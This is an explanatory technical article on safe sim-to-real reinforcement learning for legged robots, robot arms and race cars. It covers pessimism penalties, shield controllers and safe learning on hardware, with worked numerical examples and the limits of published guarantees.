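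As and colleagues also ran RAMU on the Go1. It followed the commands to the end in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, with its default settings, trained in one simulated world and SPiDR trained in many, so the result doesn't directly compare a risk measure with a pessimism penalty. As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomisation was probably the main reason for RAMU's falls, and suggest combining it with RAMU in future work.

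A simpler way to add caution is to train with a smaller budget. On the real car, As and colleagues tried policies trained with budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost went down but still exceeded the original budget, and the solver failed to find a policy that met the budget of 0. A smaller budget also adds the same caution in every state, even those the simulator models well, whereas the pessimism penalty is largest where the predictions differ most.

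These results are encouraging, but they come from two robots, a few trials and one research group. A policy that falls in a quarter of its trials would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing ten without a fall.

### What the guarantee requires

The safety theorem for SPiDR follows from the lemma in the previous section, which bounds how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost. If the penalty at each state and action is at least as large as the extra real cost that model error can cause, the penalised cost in simulation is never lower than the real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalised cost within budget is also safe in reality. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, and it doesn't bound how much reward the robot gives up.

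In practice, however, engineers can't calculate that penalty without data from the real robot, so the algorithm uses disagreement between simulated worlds as a substitute. As and colleagues justify this with a second theorem. For any state and action, it holds with whatever level of confidence the engineers choose:

largest model error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The left side is the largest distance between the next state in reality and the next state in any of the simulated worlds. On the right, v is the sum of variances from the algorithm, ε limits how far reality and each simulated world may be from the overall mixture of simulated worlds, and n is the size of the ensemble. C₁ to C₄ are positive and change slowly with n. The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but C₂ε does not.

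The penalty is λ times v, so λ must be large enough for the penalty to cover C₂ε as well. If C₂ε is 0.1 and we ignore the other factors, a disagreement of 0.01 adds 10 to the required λ, and a disagreement of 0.001 adds 100. Where the simulated worlds agree completely, no value of λ is enough. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that predictions always differ by at least some minimum amount, which As and colleagues consider reasonable because real systems are noisy.

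An error that all the simulated worlds share, such as motors that respond instantly, can therefore go unpenalised, and a larger ensemble doesn't help.

The penalty can also fail to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. In the previous section's two-action example, only the mild action is safe in reality, but the predictions for both actions have a variance of about 0.25 because the outcomes are random. The penalty is therefore about the same for both actions and has the same effect as a smaller budget. With γ at 0.9, a λ of about 0.36 leaves only the mild action within budget. A smaller λ still lets the robot take the bold action some of the time, which is unsafe in reality, and with a larger λ no policy meets the budget.

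Still, disagreement among the training worlds about one property can compensate for an error in another if both are largest in the same situations. In a simulated version of the race-car task, As and colleagues trained with a model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested in a simulator that included them. SPiDR met the budget, but RAMU and plain domain randomisation did not. This is probably because driving hard magnifies both the differences in throttle response between the training worlds and the tyre forces they left out.

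The simulated pole-on-a-cart task shows a similar pattern. Disagreement generally grew with the force of the action and was greatest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small error can change which way it falls. A penalty there discourages risky behaviour whatever the source of the error.

As and colleagues also compared the penalty with the actual difference in cost between the training and test simulators. The penalty was larger than the difference in all six tasks, though only barely for a walking humanoid. Engineers can run this check with two simulators before they have a robot, but it can't reveal an error that both simulators share.

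### How engineers choose the strength of the penalty

To choose λ, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v during training in simulation, then pick a range of λ values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. For example, if a typical v is 0.02 and an unsafe event costs 1, λ should be around 50. They then test the policy trained with the largest λ on the real robot and move to smaller values until the real cost is close to the budget.

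Only the last step uses measurements from the real robot, to recover performance. The first policy to run on the robot is trained without them, and it can be safe from its first run if the largest λ is large enough. On the race car, As and colleagues tested λ values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. The policy trained with 45 stayed within budget and still reached the target.

But the final choice of λ depends on costs measured on the real robot, so it is not zero-shot. Reducing λ until the real cost reaches the budget also uses up the margin that the penalty was meant to provide. With only five or ten trials per policy, an engineer may stop at a value whose true average cost is slightly over budget. Reducing λ one step too far also means running an unsafe policy on the real robot.

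Even the first choice of λ depends on some knowledge of the real robot. Setting the penalty about equal to the ordinary cost gives it a sensible scale, but it may still be too small to cover the simulator's errors. As and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator is. Engineers also use their knowledge of the robot to decide which properties to randomise and by how much, which determines where the simulated worlds can disagree.

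## How does a backup controller let the main policy move faster?

Engineers can also divide speed and caution between two controllers, rather than train one policy for both as in the previous section. A main policy performs the task, while a *shield* monitors the robot and takes over when the robot is about to reach a state where no action could keep it safe. The main policy can then move the robot fast in open space, because it doesn't need to leave a margin for emergencies that the shield will handle.

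A shielded robot repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The main policy proposes an action.
2. The shield calculates a *safety value*, a number that estimates how close the robot is to unavoidable harm.
3. If the safety value is past a threshold, a recovery controller acts instead, for example by braking or steadying the body.
4. Control returns to the main policy when the shield estimates that it can continue safely.

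### When to brake

Suppose that a robot is running straight at a wall. At a speed of v and a deceleration of a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop. If the wall is at distance d, a simple safety value is:

V = v²/(2a) − d

V is negative while the robot still has room to stop and positive once braking can't prevent a collision. A robot moving at 3 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.9 m to stop, so V is −1.1 when the wall is 2 m away.

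A shield with a threshold of zero brakes at the last possible moment. Engineers can add a margin so that it brakes a little earlier. Suppose the main policy normally swerves 1.1 m from a wall, and a wet floor reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², which raises the stopping distance to about 1.13 m. The table shows what happens if the swerve fails and the shield has to stop the robot.

| Margin | Shield brakes at | Dry floor | Wet floor | Interrupts normal swerves? |
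|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 m | stops at the wall | hits the wall at 1.3 m/s | no |
| 0.1 m | 1.0 m | stops 10 cm away | hits the wall at 1.0 m/s | no |
| 0.3 m | 1.2 m | stops 30 cm away | stops 7.5 cm away | yes |

The largest margin prevents both collisions, but it also makes the robot brake at every wall that the main policy would have avoided by itself. Even this margin fails on the wet floor if the brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, because the delay adds 15 cm to the stopping distance.

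Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs only 22.5 cm to stop on the dry floor. The shield can therefore let the robot pass close to obstacles slowly and cross open space quickly, without imposing one speed limit on the whole building.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off at Google in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022). Their shield took over when a four-legged robot's body was too high, too low or too tilted, or was moving sideways or rolling too fast. They halved the limits on sideways and rolling speed for a simulated robot learning to walk with its feet close together. Falls during training went from 335 to 275, which is within the variation between runs. But the shield intervened about twice as often, and the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

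### How a robot learns a safety value

A robot that can turn, stumble and slip has no simple stopping formula, so engineers often train a neural network to estimate the safety value. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, did this for a robot that navigates rooms using a camera. Without its discount factor, their safety value follows this rule:

Q(s, a) = max{g(s), min Q(s′, a′)}

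Here g(s) is the distance to the nearest obstacle with a minus sign in front, so it rises to zero on contact. The next state is s′, and a′ is the safest next action, the one that minimizes Q. The rule keeps the larger of the two numbers at each step, so Q is the value of g at the most dangerous moment on the robot's future path if it takes action a now and then drives as safely as possible. If the robot would pass obstacles at distances of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.6 m, Q is −0.1. Engineers can therefore set the threshold as a distance.

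The network learns from distances, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. In simulated training, Hsu and colleagues recorded up to 77% fewer safety violations than with earlier methods that learned safety values only from whether a collision occurred.

The safety value also depends on which controller acts next, because a state that is safe under a protective policy may no longer be safe after one more step by the task policy. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, estimate how safe the robot will be if the task policy acts for one step before the protective policy takes over. When they left out that step, performance fell by more than a third on a simulated one-legged hopper but hardly changed on the two more stable robots.

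He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, instead estimate what will happen if the main policy keeps control to the end:

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}}

ζ is positive in a collision, and l is zero or negative at the goal. V is therefore zero or negative only if the main policy would reach the goal without a collision on the way. He and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the finished main policy, which is simpler than searching for the safest possible action at every step. However, a positive V doesn't reveal whether the recovery policy can still prevent the collision. It can also mean that the robot is in no danger but will fail to reach the goal.

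Collisions are hard for a network to predict because they are sudden, so He and colleagues relabelled the last ten steps before each collision as increasingly dangerous. In simulation, this reduced the shielded robot's collision rate from 14.7% to 5.7%, while its average speed fell from 2.27 to 2.08 m/s.

### Recovery and the return of control

A robot can keep moving toward its goal during recovery. In *Agile But Safe*, the shield searches for the combination of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate that brings the robot closest to its goal over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the safety value below the threshold. The recovery policy then moves the legs to match. It may let the robot's knees touch the ground to brake harder.

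If the shield returns control too early, the robot can switch rapidly between controllers. Yu and colleagues found that this often took their simulated robots into states unfamiliar to both policies. The researchers therefore used two thresholds, so the robot had to become clearly safe again before the task policy resumed.

Yang and colleagues used a simplified physics model to predict whether the main policy would soon trigger the shield again. In the simulated narrow-walking task, looking 20 steps (0.32 seconds) ahead reduced falls from 551 to 204 with little change in reward, but the recovery controller was in use almost twice as often. The real robot's computer was too slow for this prediction, so recovery lasted a fixed one second.

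*DUGM-R* (2026) trains its recovery policy by rewarding it for moving the robot to less risky states and penalizing it if the main policy fails after taking back control. The risk estimate stays fixed during this training, so the recovery policy can't improve its score by changing the estimate.

### Learning on a real robot with few falls

The Google study used its shield to protect a real robot, a four-legged Unitree A1 weighing 12.7 kg, during training. It also penalized the main policy for triggering the shield, to encourage the policy to rely on the shield less.

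| Task on the real A1 | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | from 20% to almost 0% |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | from about 82.5% to 67.5% |

The fall count for balancing comes from *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022). The robot also learned to walk with 34% less energy than its standard trot used, and to place its feet 41% closer together than usual. Those two policies were trained from scratch on the robot, but the balancing policy was first trained in simulation.

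Here the backup controller gave the main policy freedom to experiment rather than speed. Yang and colleagues say that, without one, the methods they had compared in simulation fell on the real robot before completing even the ten runs needed for one update. The approach had limits in the balancing task, where the backup controller was still in charge two thirds of the time at the end of training.

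### What a generalisation bound promises

Hsu and colleagues add a statistical guarantee to their shield. They first train a family of policies in varied simulated rooms, then adjust how often each policy is chosen in a "Lab" stage with more realistic rooms. The guarantee applies to *success*, which means reaching the target without entering an unsafe state:

average success in new rooms ≥ average success in the Lab − √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

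N is the number of Lab rooms, and KL measures how much the Lab stage changed the mix of policies. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the random choice of Lab rooms. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which gives 99% confidence.

If the robot succeeds in 90% of Lab runs and KL is 5, a bound based on 1,000 rooms guarantees an average success rate of about 82% in new rooms. With 100 rooms, it guarantees only 65%. The bounds in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, which used a slightly tighter calculation, ranged from 70% to 90%.

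The bound doesn't require a description of how rooms vary, but the new rooms must come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. The Lab in these experiments was a simulation, so the guarantee covers real rooms only if real floors, cameras and legs behave like more samples from that simulation.

The bound is also only an average over rooms, so a guarantee of 80% success would allow the robot to fail every time in one home out of five. Those failures could be collisions or harmless timeouts.

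Hsu and colleagues also ran their shielded policy on a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces. That is a useful test of whether the system works outside simulation, but ten spaces are too few to verify a bound on the average across all homes.

### Speed and collisions in *Agile But Safe*

He and colleagues tested directly whether a shield improves the trade-off between speed and safety. A simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 had to cross a small area with eight obstacles. They trained three policies for each row of the table and tested each one in 10,000 runs. The cautious version was trained with half the usual reward for speed, and the fast version with double.

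| Simulated policy | Average speed in successful runs | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy alone, standard | 2.39 m/s | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| Main policy alone, cautious | 2.04 m/s | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| With shield, standard | 2.08 m/s | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| With shield, fast | 2.15 m/s | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| Primal-dual training, no shield | 1.41 m/s | 9.1% | 13.5% |

Adding the shield made the standard policy slower. But the fast policy with a shield was slightly faster than the cautious policy and had less than a third as many collisions. It was also faster and safer than the policy trained with the primal-dual method. In the example run that He and colleagues show, the shielded robot slowed down mainly in tight spaces, while the primal-dual policy was much slower overall, though in principle a single policy could learn to run in open areas and slow down near obstacles.

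The shield improved task success much less. It raised the share of runs in which the standard policy reached the goal from 77.3% to only 79.1%, because most of the collisions it prevented became timeouts. Dense obstacles can form dead ends that the robot can't find its way out of. Getting stuck is usually better than crashing, but the speeds in the table leave out the time lost in the runs that timed out.

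He and colleagues then ran the system on a real Go1 with no further training. It succeeded in at least nine of ten trials on each of three courses, two indoors and one outdoors. The main policy alone was faster but collided more often, and the primal-dual policy was slower and less safe than the shielded one. In demonstration runs with moving obstacles, the shielded robot averaged 1.5 m/s in a dim corridor and 2.1 m/s in a hall.

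The safety value was trained only with stationary obstacles. It also worked with some moving people and objects, but He and colleagues warn that something moving faster than the recovery policy can move the robot may still hit it.

### Work since 2024

More recent work addresses how far ahead a safety system must predict. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) studies a simulated Unitree Go2 whose planner predicts only the next 0.2 seconds, or about 0.3 m of travel at the commanded speed. At that speed, a robot that can brake at only 3 m/s² needs almost 0.4 m to stop, so a plan can look safe when a collision is already unavoidable. The method simulates longer recovery attempts to learn which short plans still let the robot avoid a collision.

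On humanoids, a shield has to account for the arms and anything they carry as well as the robot's path. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) trains a policy to alter unsafe movement commands while keeping the feasible parts. It gives the policy separate information about obstacles near each hand, body part and held object, because a general description of an obstacle doesn't show which part of the robot is about to hit it. The method increased the share of collision-free runs in both walking and reaching tasks.

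*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses safety predictions to train a walking policy, then discards them. On a real staircase, a legged robot with an ordinary policy hit its lower legs in 33 of 50 trials, each with one ascent and one descent. With the new policy, it had no such collisions in 50 trials at the same commanded speed. Training can therefore reduce collisions without a shield or a lower commanded speed, but it leaves no separate controller to intervene if the walking policy makes a mistake.

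### When the shield shares the policy's errors

The main objection to shields is that one trained in the same simulator as the main policy may be wrong in the same situations. If the simulator overestimates how well the robot can brake, the policy steers the robot too close to obstacles and the shield predicts that it can still stop.

Suppose the policy would crash in 10% of runs and the shield misses 10% of dangerous situations. If those errors are independent, 1% of runs end in a collision. If wet floors cause both errors, the figure could be as high as 10%.

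In *Agile But Safe*, the shielded robot's only collision in the dim corridor happened because the network that estimates distances from camera images missed an object. The main policy and the safety value both used those distances, so neither could respond to the object.

A shield trained in the same simulator as the main policy can still work on a real robot. Every part of *Agile But Safe* was trained in simulation, and the shielded robot succeeded in at least 27 of 30 real trials. Recovery may also transfer better than the main task, because standing still depends less on exact physics than running does. When Yu and colleagues moved three simulated robots to a different simulator, the task policies stayed safe for 15–30% of the maximum run length, compared with 75–100% for the protective policies. That result supports reusing a recovery policy, but not necessarily reusing the estimate of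 when to switch to it.

Engineers can add a safety margin to allow for errors, as in the braking example, but a larger margin may have little effect when the safety value is learned. When He and colleagues varied their threshold from −0.001 to −0.1 in simulation, the collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% and average speed hardly changed. A margin also can't help with an obstacle that the robot doesn't detect.

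Another option is to base the shield on simple known physics. The main unknown in the braking formula is the deceleration, which engineers can measure on the real floor. On the real A1, Yang and colleagues found that a conventional balance controller tuned in simulation worked better than a learned recovery policy, possibly because it had fewer settings that could be wrong. In the first round of the narrow-walking task, their shield used the recovery controller for 6.8% of steps, compared with 75.6% for a learned shield from an earlier method, Recovery RL. Neither robot fell, but the learned shield left the main policy little time to practise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulator error, because the learned shield had trained on a policy that deliberately sought out failures.

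Like a cost, such a shield covers only the hazards that engineers include. The A1's limits can't detect a person in its path.

Engineers can also calibrate the shield with real data. Yang and colleagues ran random policies on the real A1 robot and adjusted its limits until the shield prevented falls. Since they combined this calibration with simple physics, their results don't show how much each contributed.

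Yu and colleagues automate the process by starting with the protective policy alone and gradually giving the task policy more control. The search allows at most two unsafe trials. On a simulated A1 with weaker motors and a stepped floor, it scored 1,282, compared with 475 for domain randomisation alone. A more thorough search scored 1,616 but caused about ten failed trials on average, which could mean falls and repairs on a real robot.

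## How can a robot learn from real-world data without causing harm?

Engineers can use data from the real robot to correct the simulator, so that the next policy they train in it needs less caution. They can also let the robot improve its policy on the hardware. Correcting the simulator is usually safer, because the robot only has to record data from motions the engineers choose. A robot that learns on the hardware has to try actions with unknown outcomes, so the engineers need a way to limit the harm when an attempt goes wrong.

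### Correcting the simulator

To fit a simulator to a robot, engineers record a series of commands and the motion that follows. They replay the same commands in the simulator with many values of friction, mass and delay, and keep the values that reproduce the recording. Domain randomisation then needs to cover only those values, plus a margin for measurement error.

Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, trained a robot arm to hit an ice-hockey puck towards a target without sending it too close to the edge of a table. The robot didn't know the real friction, so they varied the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.7 in simulation. Suppose that the puck has to stop within 1 m, and that the real friction is 0.6. A puck with speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. A few recorded shots might narrow the range to 0.57–0.63:

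| Friction range | Fastest shot that is safe across the range | Where that shot really stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 2.8 m/s | 0.67 m |
| 0.57 to 0.63 | 3.3 m/s | 0.95 m |

The robot can't reach the last third of the permitted area with the wide range, but it can reach almost all of the area with the narrow one. However, the narrow range leaves less margin for error. If part of the table has a friction of 0.5, making it slicker than the part where the engineers recorded their shots, the slower shot chosen with the wide range stops at 0.8 m, while the faster shot chosen with the narrow range stops at 1.14 m, which is past the limit.

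One recording may not be enough, because different errors can produce the same motion. If a push of 10 newtons accelerates a box at 1 m/s², the box could weigh 5 kg and have 5 newtons of friction, or weigh 8 kg and have 2 newtons. A push of 20 newtons would distinguish the two cases, since the lighter box would accelerate at 3 m/s² and the heavier one at 2.25 m/s². Delay is easier to find if the robot starts from rest, because it is the gap between the command and the first movement.

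*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound on the cost of an imperfect estimate:

expected cost ≤ d + Lε

Here, d is the budget, ε is the average error in the estimate of the real environment, and L is the most the cost can change per unit of error. The bound assumes that the policy would meet the budget if it had an exact description of the real environment. If L is 20 and ε is 0.1, the cost can exceed the budget by up to 2, so engineers who want a real cost of at most 5 have to train with a budget of 3. If more data reduces ε to 0.025, they can train with a budget of 4.5.

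A fit can also show that the original range was badly placed. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the joint stiffness and damping of a simulated KUKA arm between 10 and 1,000. After comparing simulated torques with the real arm's, they settled on 10 for stiffness and 20 for damping, at or near the bottom of the range. If they drew the values evenly, only about 2% of the training simulations had a stiffness below 30. They used the fitted simulator to test policies, not to train a new one with a narrower range, so their experiments don't show how much the fit would have reduced the policy's caution.

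### Choosing among policies made in simulation

Kaushik and colleagues used real data to choose among policies they had already made in simulation, rather than to narrow the friction range. For each area of the table where the puck might have to stop, their algorithm searched for the safest shot and stored it in a *repertoire*. It scored each shot's safety by how close the puck came to the edge in the worst of the simulated conditions.

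On the real robot, two statistical models predict the reward and the safety score of every stored shot. The models start from the simulated results, and each real shot updates them. The method, called SafeAPT, then uses safe *Bayesian optimisation*, which means that it picks the shot with the greatest expected improvement in reward, after ruling out every shot that fails this test:

predicted safety − κ × uncertainty ≥ safety limit

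Suppose the puck must stay at least 10 cm from the edge and κ is 2. If the model predicts that the puck will stop 25 cm from the edge, with an uncertainty of 10 cm, the left side is 25 − 2 × 10 = 5 cm, so the robot may not try the shot. If a few safer shots reduce the uncertainty to 5 cm, the left side rises to 15 cm and the robot may try it.

With κ at 2, each shot has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit if the model's uncertainty is accurate. Over 15 independent shots, the chance of at least one violation could still reach 29%.

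In the real experiment, Kaushik and colleagues placed the target 10 cm from the boundary of the safe area and gave the robot 15 nine-second shots. They repeated this eight times, with a new repertoire each time, and the robot never broke the safety limit. It needed both varied simulation and real data to do this. On average, it broke the limit 4.4 times per experiment when it trusted the simulated safety scores instead of updating them with real data, and 3.0 times when its repertoire came from only one simulated friction value.

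SafeAPT can only choose from its repertoire, so it can't discover a better shot that wasn't found in simulation. More recent methods change the policy itself.

### Limiting torque while performance is poor

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, assumed that a robot would make mistakes in a new environment and limited the damage that each one could do. Their robot starts with a low limit on the torque of its motors, and the limit rises as the robot becomes safer. After each round of learning, the algorithm sets:

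torque limit = damage limit / predicted unsafety rate

The unsafety rate is the share of time steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule. The predicted rate is the measured rate plus two allowances, one for a change in the robot's torque limit and one for a change in its policy, because either change may make the robot less safe.

Suppose the damage limit is 0.5, as in most of the simulated tests. If the robot is unsafe 30% of the time and the allowances are 7% and 13%, the predicted rate is 50% and the torque limit is 1 newton-metre. If the measured rate later falls to 5% and the allowances to 2% and 13%, the predicted rate falls to 20% and the torque limit can rise to 2.5 newton-metres. The algorithm never raises the limit by more than 5% per round, so going from 0.1 to 1 newton-metre takes at least 48 rounds.

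A starting torque below the damage limit guarantees that a robot stays within the limit even if it is always unsafe. Held and colleagues couldn't start that low on their real robot, a PR2, because its joints had too much friction. They had to start at 1.8 newton-metres, above the damage limit of 1.3. The robot would have exceeded the limit if it had been unsafe more than 72% of the time, but in three runs it stayed within the limit.

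The PR2 also swirled a full cup of almonds for about eight minutes. With torque limits, it spilled 7.8 almonds on average over five trials, compared with 18.2 without them.

The formula assumes that damage is proportional to torque. This is plausible for an arm that bumps into things, but a legged robot with weak motors may fall over. Most of the newer methods in this section leave the robot at full strength and limit risk in other ways.

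### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, combines real-world learning with a *baseline policy*, one that engineers already consider safe. This may be a cautious policy from a simulator, such as one trained with SPiDR's pessimism penalty. A second policy explores, and the baseline policy takes over before the exploration becomes too expensive:

1. The exploring policy proposes an action on the real robot.
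2. A learned model predicts the cost still to come if the robot takes that action and the baseline policy then finishes the run. It adds a pessimism penalty where it is uncertain.
3. The algorithm adds this prediction to the cost of the run so far. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. If not, the baseline policy acts instead.
4. After the run, the algorithm retrains the model on all the real data so far.
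5. The exploring policy practises in the updated model, and the process repeats.

As in SPiDR, the penalty depends on disagreement within an ensemble, here of neural networks instead of simulated worlds.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already spent 6. (This example ignores discounting.) If the predicted further cost is 3, the total is 9 and the robot may take the action. If the predicted further cost is 5, the total is 11 and the baseline policy takes over.

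The check works because an action's predicted cost includes letting the baseline policy finish the run from wherever the action leads. If the robot takes the action with a predicted cost of 3 and its next proposal fails the check, it can hand control to the baseline policy and still expect a total cost of no more than 9.

Real data gradually allows the robot to do more. Suppose 2 of the 5 units of predicted cost in the example are a penalty for uncertainty. If later runs reduce the penalty to 0.5, the predicted cost falls to 3.5 and the total to 9.5, so the robot may take the action it previously had to avoid.

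A shield like those in the previous section responds to how dangerous the robot's current situation is. SOOPER also takes into account the safety cost accumulated so far in the run, so it may allow an action early in a run if that cost is low and refuse the same action late in a run if it is high.

### Why imagined runs end at the handover

The exploring policy trains on simulated runs in the learned model. Each run ends where the baseline policy would take over on the real robot. The exploring policy receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of the reward the baseline policy would collect from that point.

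For example, suppose the baseline policy earns a reward of 20 by driving slowly around some obstacles. A shortcut between them would earn 50 if completed, but the safety check would interrupt it after the robot had earned 5, and the baseline policy would earn another 15 from there. A fast route around the outside stays within the budget and earns 35.

If imagined runs continued past the handover, the shortcut would score 50 in them and the robot would keep trying it, even though each real attempt would end in a handover and earn only 20. When imagined runs end at the handover, the shortcut scores 20 and the outside route scores 35, so the policy learns the outside route. The policy can score higher than the baseline policy only by finding something better that the robot is allowed to do.

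This also lets engineers train the exploring policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the handovers already account for the cost budget. In two simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues found that robots trained with the early endings relied on the baseline policy less and less, while robots trained without them continued to incur high costs.

A robot that avoided everything uncertain would never collect the data that reduces uncertainty. SOOPER therefore gives the exploring policy a bonus, in runs generated by its model, for actions where the model's predictions are uncertain. On the real robot, the same uncertainty raises the safety check's estimate of harm, and the robot carries out an unfamiliar action only if that estimate stays within the safety limit.

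The baseline policy is also a useful starting point for learning. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target, which made it harder to find. Exploration policies that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 runs. A version that started from the baseline policy and whose only emergency response was to brake stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

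### The test on a real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on much the same remote-controlled race car task as SPiDR, with three tyres as obstacles. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays in both its controls and the motion-capture system that tracked it. They trained the baseline policy in a simulator, let the car continue learning on the hardware, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

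By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the baseline policy. Its cost stayed within the budget throughout training, including the early rounds, when the model was based on little real data.

They then repeated the experiment with a baseline policy trained on recorded driving instead of in a simulator. The recording contained about ten minutes of real driving by the earlier simulator-trained policy. The car again improved while its cost stayed within the budget.

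These are good results for learning on hardware, but the reported collision figures are averages over five repetitions, so an individual run may have exceeded the budget. Collisions were again measured by the car's kinetic energy, so staying within the budget doesn't rule out light contact.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every round of learning, with a probability that engineers choose in advance. The proof depends on several assumptions:

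- The baseline policy meets the budget in every version of the world that the initial model considers plausible, and the real world is one of them.
- The model's uncertainty is accurate, so the robot's true behaviour always lies within the range that the model predicts.
- The robot's motion, reward and cost change gradually with its state and action, and engineers know how fast they can change.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent from one step to the next.

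The safety of the baseline policy matters most. Suppose the robot has used 6 of its budget of 10, and the model predicts that the baseline policy will need at most another 3. If it actually needs 7, the total is 13. More data may teach the model to hand over to the baseline policy earlier, but that doesn't help if the baseline policy exceeds the budget even when it controls the whole run.

Simulation alone can't provide that assurance, so engineers need separate evidence that the baseline policy is safe before learning starts.

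The race car didn't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions either, because its cost jumps from zero to the full kinetic energy at the moment of contact instead of changing gradually. The experiment shows that the method can work when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In simulation, SOOPER also stayed within the budget when Wendl and colleagues disturbed the robot's commands by up to a quarter of their maximum, using noise that didn't follow a bell curve.

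SOOPER also learns in separate runs, with a reset to a new starting position after each one. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

Another approach is to replace the baseline policy in stages, adopting each new candidate only after it passes a safety test. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), one such method, Dejavu, stayed safe in three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. A method that updated the policy directly earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit. All of these experiments used a simulated environment in place of the real world.

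### Adapting to a real arm without forgetting

A robot may need to continue learning after deployment because its joints wear and its surroundings change. Josifovski and colleagues studied this with a real KUKA arm. Their method, safe continual domain adaptation, first trains a policy in varied simulations, then calculates which neural network parameters matter most in those simulations. As the policy learns on the real arm, the method penalises changes to those parameters so that the policy adapts without forgetting its general skill.

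The arm used two joints to reach four targets in turn, with 100 runs of up to ten seconds at each target. If a joint reached its safety limit, the run ended and the robot incurred a cost. During this stage, Josifovski and colleagues set the cost limit to a tenth of its value in simulation. They compared several ways of adapting, with five repetitions of each:

- Policies that learned only from reward moved faster, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. They did not recover.
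- Policies that learned from both reward and cost came within the stricter limit on average. They did so partly by slowing down near the target, or by staying away from a target close to a joint limit, which reduced their reward.
- Without the penalty on changes, the safe policies adapted faster but became worse at the other targets. With it, they improved the combined score for reward and cost across all four targets, which none of the alternatives did.

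They also tested the method on a grasping task, in which the arm had to position a gripper over a small box without hitting the stand. After 100 practice runs on the hardware, the average cost fell to zero and the success rate rose from 20% to 60%. With five repetitions, the improvement could be as small as three successful grasps instead of one.

The policy learns from violations, and the method doesn't predict whether an action will be safe before the robot tries it. The arm can tolerate violations because a run stops at the joint limits, which in the grasping task were set 10 degrees short of the mechanical ones. This approach would be much riskier if the first violation could injure someone.

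Josifovski and colleagues also assume that any change in the real robot stays within the range they simulated, and their method can't detect a change outside that range.

### Learning on a full-size race car

Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with a full-size race car, in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*. They trained a model of the car on data from a simple physics simulator and a detailed racing simulator, then corrected it with real driving. As in SOOPER, the car learned from the model and kept updating it. The planner subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where its estimates disagree. Unlike SOOPER, the method has no cost budget and no baseline policy to take over.

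The first 11 minutes of real data came from fixed manoeuvres, such as full-throttle acceleration and driving in circles. The car then learned on an oval track in four stages, each adding data for the next. The table compares its results with those of a conventional controller that plans using a physics model.

| | Real data beforehand | Successful runs | Average largest distance outside the track limit | Best valid time |
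|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | 1.53 m | none |
| Stage 2 | 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 0.30 m | 51.43 s |
| Stage 3 | 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 0.26 m | 50.18 s |
| Stage 4 | 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 0.32 m | 49.55 s |
| Conventional controller | – | all | 0.87 m | 52.47 s |

With 44 minutes of real data, the car was about 6% faster than the conventional controller and stayed closer to the track. Real driving made up only about 1% of the stored training data at that point, and the simulated data was essential. When Remonda and colleagues tried the method with real data alone, the car drove so erratically that they stopped the test for safety.

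The penalty for uncertainty also seems to reduce incidents. In a simulated version of the task on a different track, the car drove about 38 miles between incidents with the penalty and 8 miles without it.

However, 10 of the 32 runs across the four stages of learning on the real car were unsuccessful. Even the three successful runs in the first stage produced no valid time, which required the car to stay within 1 m of the track limit. The method is therefore suitable for a closed track, where a car can leave the course without hitting anyone, but not for learning among people.

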